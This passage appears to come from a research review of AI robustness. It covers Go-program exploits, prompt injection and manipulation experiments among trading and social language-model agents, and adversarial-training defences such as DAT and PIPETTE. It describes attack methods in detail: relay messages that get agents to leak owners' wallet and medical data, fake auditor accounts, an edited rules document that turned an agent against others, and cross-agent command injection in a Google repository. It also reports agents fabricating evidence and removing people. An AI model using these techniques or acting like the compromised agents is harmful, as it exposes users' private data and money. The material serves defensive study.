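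KataGo's developers released transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching self-play to them in late August. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but the project's announcements include no tests against trained attackers. The new networks are stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat, and could be more robust. Training a new attacker against them would test this.

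### How far the results apply to language-model agents

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to make an AI system robust. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program is already far better than people, and playing safely never conflicts with playing well, because a perfect player would do both. They reason that if defences fail in Go, they will probably also fail for systems that read arbitrary text and pursue less clearly defined goals.

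The Go attackers had other advantages over someone attacking a commercial agent. They could practice without limit against a frozen program, which a company can prevent unless its model is openly available. A single capture can also decide a game of Go, whereas a purchasing agent that makes one bad deal may lose little if its owner limits its spending. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

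The explanation based on self-play applies most directly to agents that learn to negotiate or trade against copies of themselves. It applies less directly to language models, which learn mostly from human text, a far more varied source than one program's games. Language models resemble KataGo more closely in how poorly their defences generalise. KataGo learned to handle one ring and lost to the next, much as language models that learned to refuse one kind of jailbreak often remained open to others.

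Attackers can also respond to defences in the same way in both settings, by repeating their search against the new defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, does this with each newly hardened detector. As in Go, training can make attacks much harder without eliminating them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training an attacker and a defender together cut one adaptive attack's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%.

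The reasoning a language model does before it acts is roughly like search in Go. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the search relied on the same network that misjudged the ring. Extra reasoning may have a similar limit when a model uses it to check its own mistaken judgement. A check such as a fixed spending limit doesn't depend on that judgement.

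## What happens when language-model agents trade and talk with each other?

In trading experiments with AI agents, several leading models resisted crude manipulation but still made mistakes that a rival could profit from. When agents also exchange messages, one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, so an attack can harm people whose agents the attacker never contacted. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and test platforms, but MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate supplier deals.

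Some of these failures come from competitors, which may lie to get a better deal. Others come from malicious attackers trying to steal or cause damage. Agents also make errors that would occur even if every other agent were honest.

### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which AI agents represent customers and businesses. Each customer wants one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two amenities, such as parking. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. At the start, the customer's agent isn't told which businesses offer everything the customer wants, and the businesses' agents aren't told the customer's budget.

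The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − price,

where V is twice the average price of the items, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an order costs $20 on average. The customer gains $22 by paying $18 to a suitable restaurant, but loses $15 by paying $15 to one that lacks the parking. When the directory returned only the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain that customers could achieve.

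Bansal and colleagues then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. Some of it was ordinary dishonest advertising, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about rivals' food. The rest was prompt injection, with instructions for the customer's agent to choose the business or avoid its competitors.

These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Qwen3-14B paid dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

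A seller who uses these tactics to win customers is competing, even if the tactic is a prompt injection. But the sellers in this experiment couldn't learn from their failures, because the researchers wrote the text in advance. Sonnet 4.5's result is therefore good evidence that it resists these static attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist a seller who keeps revising its description until something works.

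Sellers could also win customers without deception by answering first. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most conditions the models almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues infer that a better offer would usually lose if it arrived late, so businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better products. This bias is a plain error, but competition would give sellers a reason to exploit it, and a test that covered only manipulation would miss it.

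Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the directory returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, which could then make the first proposal.

### Absurd arguments for a low price

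In 2026, Huang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has 10 coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away, and each tries to maximise its cash plus the value of its beans.

The seller starts with ten beans, and the buyer starts with $30 in cash. Each bean is worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer. At $5 a bean, the buyer can afford six. The seller then has $46 in cash and beans, and the buyer has $48 worth of beans. Both gain, as they do at any price between $4 and $8. At $3 a bean, the buyer can afford all ten and ends with $80 worth of beans, while the seller ends with $30, which is $10 less than it started with. The buyer therefore has a strong incentive to push the price below $4.

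To find ways of doing this, Huang and colleagues had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies, about 12 per article. GPT-5 played the buyer, with one strategy as its instructions. One buyer, based on an article about people cut off by rising seas, described the seller as stranded and offered to rescue it. Another, based on an article about neural networks, claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Others cited a fictitious treaty on coffee prices.

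The table shows how often each model, as the seller, accepted a deal worse than walking away.

| Seller | Ordinary games | Games against the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 17.1% |

If GPT-5 also lost 0.5% of ordinary games, it would have less than a 1% chance of playing 1,000 without a loss, so the strategies probably caused its losses. The cause is less clear for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, because without results from ordinary games we can't tell how many of its losses were errors it would have made against any buyer.

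These buyers were competitors, since they lied to get cheaper beans and had no separate aim of harming the seller. A fixed rule against selling below $4 would have prevented every loss, whatever the buyer said.

### How well would the best strategy work?

Huang and colleagues warn that an agent managing a bank account could lose money on one transaction in 200. That rate would overstate the danger if few of the agent's trading partners used strategies that cause these losses, but it could greatly understate the danger from a rival who finds the best strategy and keeps using it.

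Let rᵢ be the share of games in which strategy i makes the seller lose. The reported rate is an average over the n strategies in the test:

average loss rate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ.

A rival who has identified the best strategy achieves the maximum of the rᵢ instead. An average of 0.5% could mean that every strategy works once in 200 games, in which case choosing among them doesn't help. It could also mean that one strategy in 200, or about 150 out of 30,000, works every time and the others never do. The rival would then need about 200 negotiations to find a winning strategy and could win every game afterwards.

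Playing each successful strategy in 100 new games against GPT-5 would show which possibility is closer to the truth. The strategies would win about one game in 200 in one case and every game in the other. The games have to be new because some strategies will have won the first time by luck. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

The average also can't show which model is safest against a well-prepared rival. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less often than GPT-5 overall, but the best strategy against it could still work more reliably than the best strategy against GPT-5. Jain and colleagues found this kind of weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resisted most attacks but usually accepted one type of forged message.

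### Were the arguments outside the models' training?

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that safety training doesn't cover such strange arguments. They observed that models handled familiar tactics well, for example by identifying the tactic in their reasoning and refusing to lower the price. They suggest that a model with no learned response to an argument tends to go along with it.

The experiment can't confirm this, because Huang and colleagues did not report loss rates for familiar tactics. The strategies did make the conversations more varied, and a measure of phrasing shared between games fell from 0.85 to 0.47. But that measure compares the games with each other, not with the models' training data.

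Credulity could also explain the losses. Several of the arguments rest on a false claim, such as that the beans will soon be worthless, and a seller who believed this would be right to accept $3. If credulity is the cause, familiar lies might work as well as strange ones. In Piche and colleagues' coin game, for example, a large model accepted a simple misstatement of the rules.

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, recounted by Huang and colleagues, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI system running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss. The journalists invented business reasons for their requests and gave it fake official documents. Forged paperwork is a common kind of fraud, so credulity explains the AI's behavior at least as well as unfamiliarity does.

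A better test would pair each strange argument with a familiar lie that makes the same claim, and have the buyers using each one demand the same price. If the familiar lies succeeded as often, strangeness would not be the cause. A third group of buyers could demand that price without a reason, to show how many losses come from persistence alone. Researchers could also test whether an open model with public training data loses more often to arguments that are rare in that data.

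Huang and colleagues promised to measure agents' resistance in a later release. Microsoft Research has since introduced SocialReasoning-Bench, which tests agents on scheduling meetings and negotiating purchases with parties who have their own goals and private information. It is unclear whether this is that release. The three seller models in the coffee experiment all date from 2025, so their loss rates may not apply to current models.

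Competitors can also combine bargaining with attacks, so a company can't assume that its commercial rivals will only bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between AI negotiators. According to MIT Sloan, one of the agents that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, which security researchers study as an attack, to try to make its opponents reveal private information.

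### A message that keeps moving

Trading agents usually deal with one counterparty at a time, but on a shared platform they can also forward a message to agents that its original sender never contacted. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent represented a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. The agents could post in a forum, vote on posts, send private messages and trade. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they had weeks of past conversations when the attacks began.

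In one attack, the researchers sent an agent a message styled as a relay game, with instructions to disclose its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the owners paid for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account gives that figure only as the number of agents on the whole platform.

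Six out of six doesn't mean that every agent would comply. If the six were a random sample, the result is compatible with a compliance rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. A simple model shows why the rate matters. Let p be the chance that an agent complies, and suppose that agents decide independently and the message always goes to a new one. If each agent forwards it once, the first refusal ends the chain, and the average number of agents that comply before then is

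p/(1 − p).

This is about 1.6 when p is 61% and 9 when p is 90%. If each agent instead forwards the message to k others, the number of compliant agents is multiplied by about kp at each step. When k is 2, the message spreads widely if more than half the agents comply and dies out if fewer do. Raising the refusal rate from 40% to 60% would therefore stop the spread, though 40% of the agents that received the message would still give away their owners' data.

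The researchers also used intermediaries to hide an attack's origin. They asked one agent to welcome another to the platform and report what it learned. The intermediary wrote its own questionnaire, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The intermediary repeated the attacker's pretext but did not mention the attacker, so the target saw only friendly questions from another agent.

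### False accusations and false witnesses

The researchers next manipulated an agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They also prompted a few others to upvote the post and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The original poster wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, including a claim that the accused had been testing its access to restricted information. One agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

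This discussion started with a malicious lie. Most of the agents that joined in had nothing to gain from the lie, so they probably prolonged the discussion by mistake rather than out of malice. How much malice and error each contributed is unknown, because the account doesn't separate the comments that the researchers prompted from those that followed.

Another attack exploited agents' attempts to check a claim. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told the victim about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One summarised its private conversations with five others, and another added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions. Some refused, including one that replied, "a chorus is not a credential." Microsoft Research does not report what share refused.

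The agents that complied had been cautious enough to look for confirmation, but they looked where the attacker told them to. They mistakenly treated three accounts as independent sources.

There were early signs of resistance. A few agents began to post security warnings without being told to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This suggests that agents can learn from each other's warnings, but there was no comparison group that hadn't seen the statement. The agents may have resisted partly because they remembered the earlier attacks, since memory alone helped defenders in Jain and colleagues' contests.

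Warnings spread in much the same way as false accusations. Agents upvoted both the privacy statement and the lie about the suspicious agent, so votes on this platform did not reliably show which warnings were true.

### Two weeks on shared chat servers

Agents can also mislead each other without an attacker's help. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines, and connected them to two chat servers. Four agents ran on the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. They wanted to find out what could go wrong, and the results don't show how often it would.

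In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another called Flux, hoping to start an endless conversation. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, an error the researcher had not planned, and posted its source code publicly to compare the two copies. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did nothing about it. Flux recovered after about six minutes.

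A more direct request did produce a loop. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. The agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. This was a modest amount, but the researcher owned neither agent, and their owners had not agreed to pay for it.

The clearest malicious case involved a document that changed after Ash had accepted it. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the chat server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added special days when agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the rules, Ash emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash sent the link to a third agent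 without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to that agent too. Checking the document once would not have protected Ash, because the researcher added the harmful instructions after Ash already trusted it.

In another study, a researcher tried to make an agent post a disguised message telling other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the message and refused, and it also refused when the instructions appeared in an image. By contrast, six agents forwarded Microsoft's relay game. The difference may come from the models or from the messages, since disguised text looks much more like a known attack than a game does. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which matters more.

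Agents also helped each other. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After they posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to learn about their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests from then on.

Agreement between the same two agents gave much weaker protection in another test. A researcher wrote to both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen account, so they would probably have trusted the impostor if the theft had been real. They then treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same account.

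In one case, a researcher told Ash a fictional password and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash reset its email program, which cut off its own access but left the message on the server. It later described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent outside the study then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, even though the password's owner had asked for the deletion. Shapira and colleagues don't describe anyone trying to cause this accusation, so it appears to be a mistake by an agent that knew only part of the story.

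### One agent recruits another at Google

In a 2026 case, agents with different permissions created a security flaw in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a set of tools for building agents. According to *I'll Just Call You*, a report from the company Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), the repository used two kinds of agent. A public agent read proposed code changes from anyone, commented on them and added labels. A restricted agent could do more, but obeyed commands only in comments from trusted accounts.

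The public agent posted from one of those trusted accounts, so an outsider who persuaded it to post a command could make the restricted agent obey. Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the system. The public agent at first ignored the request, apparently because its instructions told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributors. It complied once Lisichkin presented the command as a routine step under those guidelines, so this attack worked by looking ordinary, unlike the coffee buyers' arguments.

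The restricted agent's settings also let it run any command on the machine it was using. An attacker could have used this to edit other people's comments and fake an approval for malicious code. A person would still have had to accept the code, which Google gave as its reason for not paying Lisichkin a reward. Google did strengthen the repository's defences.

Google had meanwhile added new agents with a similar flaw. One analysed problem reports from the public and could trigger another that wrote code to fix the problems. The second agent had access to passwords and keys for Google's systems, which an attacker might have been able to steal. Lisichkin reported this in early June, and Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July. Google judged the danger smaller than it first appeared, because any code would have had to pass a further internal review.

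Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The flaws were in a live system, but Lisichkin tested the first attack only in the replica and credits Google's other safeguards with preventing a compromise. Another researcher had already made the live public agent post a harmless marker, and Lisichkin gave Google a record of further attempts by others to manipulate the repository's agents.

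Both agents worked for the same organisation, so they were not competing. The danger came from a possible malicious outsider and a design error. The restricted agent checked which account had posted a command, but not who had written the instructions behind it. Better training might have made the public agent harder to persuade, but the restricted agent would still have obeyed any command the public agent posted.

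## Can training on attacks cover attacks not yet seen?

Training a model on attacks can protect it against some attacks that were not in its training data, provided that the training attacks differ in technique and not only in wording. Two research projects in 2026 tried to increase this variety, one for jailbreaks and one for prompt injections. Both made unseen attacks succeed much less often in their own tests. Neither can guarantee protection against an attacker who searches for attacks that the training left out.

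### A search inside the training

Adversarial training minimises the empirical robust risk, which is the average loss after the worst permitted change to each training example. It alternates between searching for that change and updating the model to do better on the changed example. The most damaging change may differ after each update, so training has to repeat the search.

Searching over text for attacks is slow because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Developers of language models therefore often search over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each piece of text. The search can adjust these numbers gradually, though the result may not correspond to any real text.

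Training on attacks can fail because the search for damaging changes near each training example misses some, or because the examples leave out whole kinds of input.

### Prompts generated from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues proposed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) to reduce the second failure, which can leave the population robust risk high even when the empirical robust risk is low. DAT starts from a harmful answer and generates many different prompts that could have led to it.

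Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily work backward from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can write a plausible prompt to precede a given harmful answer. Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, an open diffusion model, to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in a standard collection. For each request, they kept the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600.

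They then ran the inner search on the embeddings of these prompts. Let y be the harmful answer, x a generated prompt, δ a change to its embeddings and r a refusal, and let f(y | x) be the probability that the model answers x with y. The training minimises

E[ max over δ of ( log f(y | x + δ) − log f(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · D(f),

where E is the average over harmful answers and generated prompts. The first part is high when the model prefers the harmful answer to the refusal. For example, if the search raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.2 and lowers that of the refusal from 0.5 to 0.1, the difference in logarithms rises from −3.9 to +0.7, and the update pushes it back down. D(f) measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have drifted from the original model's, and λ sets how much that drift counts.

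### What the bound covers

Hu and colleagues prove that a good prompt generator makes the training risk a good guide to the population risk. Let N(x | y) be the natural probability of prompt x given the harmful answer y, and let G(x | y) be the generator's probability. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The robust loss always lies between −M and M.
- The total variation distance between N(x | y) and G(x | y), averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts.

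For any single answer y, the average loss under N and the average loss under G can then differ by at most 2M times the distance between them. Averaging over the answers gives

|R_N(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_N is the robust risk over natural prompts and R_G is the risk over generated ones.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, but nobody can measure ε directly because the true distribution of natural prompts is unknown. The experiments also depart from the theorem, because Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective of every 1,000 prompts, whereas R_G is an average over all the generator's prompts.

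Even a very small ε would not protect against an attacker who chooses which prompts to send. Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal, so M is 1. Suppose also that the generator matches natural prompts except that it never produces one style, which accounts for 1% of natural prompts. Then ε is 0.01, and the two risks differ by at most 0.02. If the trained model answers every request in the missing style and refuses everything else, its population risk is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the style succeeds every time. The bound limits R(f, Q) when Q is the natural distribution of such prompts, but it sets no useful limit on R(f, Q(f)).

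### How well did the generated prompts work?

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 harmful requests with five attacks: strings optimised by GCG, prompts revised by another language model, random misspellings and scrambled words, repeated sampling of responses to the unaltered request, and prompts from a diffusion model. The scrambling and sampling attacks could each make up to 1,000 attempts per request. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded at least once against Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

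| Training | Any of the five attacks | Diffusion prompts | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Inner search on the original prompts | 88% | 88% | 13% |
| MixAT, which adds optimised text attacks | 77% | 77% | 4% |
| Generated prompts without the inner search | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 36% | 32% | 8% |

DAT's rate was 36%, compared with 77% for the next best method. On the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18% and 75%. The fourth row also shows that varied prompts can't replace the inner search. Without it, the model resisted most diffusion prompts but failed against scrambled words.

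However, almost all of DAT's advantage over MixAT comes from the diffusion prompts, and the same method generated DAT's training prompts. On Llama, MixAT resisted three of the other four attacks slightly better than DAT, and the scrambled words slightly worse. On Qwen, the highest success rate among those four attacks was 5% for both methods. The test requests came from a different collection, so the result shows that the protection extends to new requests, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as motivation for DAT, but neither is among the five attacks they tested.

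Training on more prompts helped when the prompts were effective. Raising the number per request from one to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000 left the success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective prompt.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Defending an agent against prompt injection is harder than teaching a model to refuse, because the agent must ignore the injected instructions and still finish the user's task. Developers commonly run an automated attacker against the agent, save all the injections that work and train the agent on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training data.

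He and colleagues compared two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each attacked two small open models on 560 simulated tasks. The researchers then trained copies of the models on each attacker's injections, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Imitation taught it to repeat what the original model had done when there was no injection.

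The test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks absent from the training. One was a static attack that imitates conversation formatting. The other two were searches that revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The rows marked PIPETTE use attacks collected by He and colleagues' own system.

| Model | Source of training attacks | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
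|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 (27.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 (47.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 (20.0%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 (25.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 (27.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 4 (10.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer only 33%, yet PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence under reinforcement learning. The same happened in three of the four setups, but this is weak evidence, because in the other three setups the two defences differed by only one or two tasks. The gap between 19 and 11 is not conclusive either. If both versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine, according to a standard test that treats the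 two results as independent.

PIPETTE's collections were the largest and produced the strongest defences in all four setups, so size itself does no harm. But the comparison shows that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value for training. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a company that boasts of testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks may have tested it against the same attack many times.

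### Why an attacker repeats itself

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, the tendency of an automated attacker to repeat a few successful techniques instead of finding new ones. This follows from the way the attackers learn. For each task, the attacker writes a group of injections and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each injection according to its advantage:

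advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one injection in a group of four succeeds by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure's is about −0.6. The attacker becomes more likely to make this claim and less likely to try the other three approaches, even if one of them would have worked after a small revision. Eventually all four injections may succeed by making the same claim. Every reward then equals the average, so training does not encourage the attacker to try anything else.

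Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. When their attacker trained against a single model, it often settled on a narrow class of techniques. Training it against many models with different strengths encouraged it to look for each model's particular weakness. After training against nine models, it found attacks on one that did not always work on the other eight.

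Rewards for varied wording don't fix mode collapse. RL-Hammer tested rewards for injections that shared few phrases or had very different embeddings. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text, but kept using the same technique. PISmith rewards randomness in word choice, but it reduces this reward once attacks start to succeed, which is when training most favors repetition. Wording is also a misleading measure of variety because each task has its own names, addresses and account numbers, so two injections can share almost no words and still work in the same way.

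Training on such a collection can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it hasn't seen. An earlier study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of static ones and trained Qwen3-4B on both. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. The trained model was better at resisting attacks like those in the training data, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

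### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE gives the attacker an extra reward when an injection succeeds in a new way. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An algorithm converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. When a new injection succeeds, another language model grades how fully the known techniques explain it, and the system converts the grade to a score E between 0 and 1.
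4. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the set of techniques. It keeps the old descriptions and adds those of injections that the old set explained poorly.

The second step minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁. The columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the basic techniques, and Γ gives the weight of each technique in each description. The first term penalises error in reconstructing the descriptions. The second keeps most entries of Γ at zero, so that each description uses only a few techniques.

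The extra reward is s · (1 − E), where s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful rewording of a known technique with E = 0.95 earns 0.05, while a successful injection using an unfamiliar technique with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. A strange injection that fails earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The set of techniques keeps growing, so a new technique stops earning much once the attacker has used it for a while.

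He and colleagues used the same score to check whether each collection covered the techniques in an unseen attack. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached 0.60. The check favours PIPETTE because its attacker trained on a reward based on that score. Nobody has compared the grader's judgments with people's. The evidence from the earlier study is also modest. After five rounds with a similar reward, the unseen attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 25% without that reward. The researchers do not claim that narrow coverage fully explains the weaker defences.

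### Persistent attackers after the training

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest text contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned action serves the user's request. He et al. used the two searches to attack agents trained this way, and counted an attack as successful if any of its roughly 250 attempts hijacked the task.

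| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

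These are large improvements on a demanding set of tasks. He et al. chose the 40 tasks because static attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates measure performance on tasks where that model was known to be vulnerable. The sample is small. If it were drawn at random from such tasks, four successes in 40 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

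The attackers adapted only by revising their injections after seeing the agent's actions. They had no instructions about PIPETTE's checks, and the model writing the injections had just four billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues' attacker did better against MELON once it had information about how the defence worked, and a stronger attacker who designed injections around PIPETTE's checks might do considerably better than 10%.

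### Measuring variety separately from success

PIPETTE measures variety against techniques that its own attacker discovered, so its scores can't easily be compared with another system's. A fixed list, such as PIAtlas, makes such comparisons possible. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) build this list by sorting prompt injections according to what they manipulate: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a defence can read it, the reason to comply, the imagined situation, or the form of the answer. These six classes divide into 34 techniques and more than 130 narrower ones. The classification doesn't depend on the attacker's goal or on how the text reaches the agent.

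In *AUTOPI* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the share of techniques on the list that produce at least one successful injection. Their attacker, AutoPI, writes an injection for every narrow technique and revises each failure up to three times, stopping when one succeeds. The table compares AutoPI with other attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. All success rates were measured under the same compute limit.

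| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained beforehand | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, trained beforehand | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker in Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep, so it is the better choice for measuring how often an agent fails. But over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority, so a developer who wants varied training data may learn more from AutoPI's sweep.

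Coverage also affects how far to trust a robustness test. Suppose a test measures, for each class of attack it includes, the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker limited to that class. If the test includes only some classes, the lowest share it finds can't be lower than the lowest across all classes, and may be much higher. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind example in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

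AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list used to measure their variety. To reduce this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every successful injection without knowing which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still led, but by much less than 31 to 22. Over the full set of scenarios, on a measure that didn't use the list, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's or more varied.

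Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their results show how to measure the variety of attacks but not how much protection training on an extra technique provides.

### Refusals and unfinished tasks

An agent that never acts is immune to prompt injection, so a low attack success rate may reflect a less useful agent. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 15% of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 40%. After reinforcement learning on the same attacks, it completed 30%. The drop under reinforcement learning, He and colleagues suggest, occurs because the reward is zero both when an agent obeys an injection and when it ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task, so the agent can't tell from the reward which mistake it made.

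PIPETTE adds a reward for each token that the agent writes. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can compare how likely the agent would be to write each token under two opposite instructions:

token reward = log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ].

The reward is positive for tokens that suit an agent ignoring the injection, even if the task later fails. With this addition, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, up from 62% before any training. The small gains could be due to chance, but the usual drop in ordinary task completion disappeared. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B still completed fewer of users' tasks after training, finishing 97.5% during the searches before training and 87.5% to 90% afterwards.

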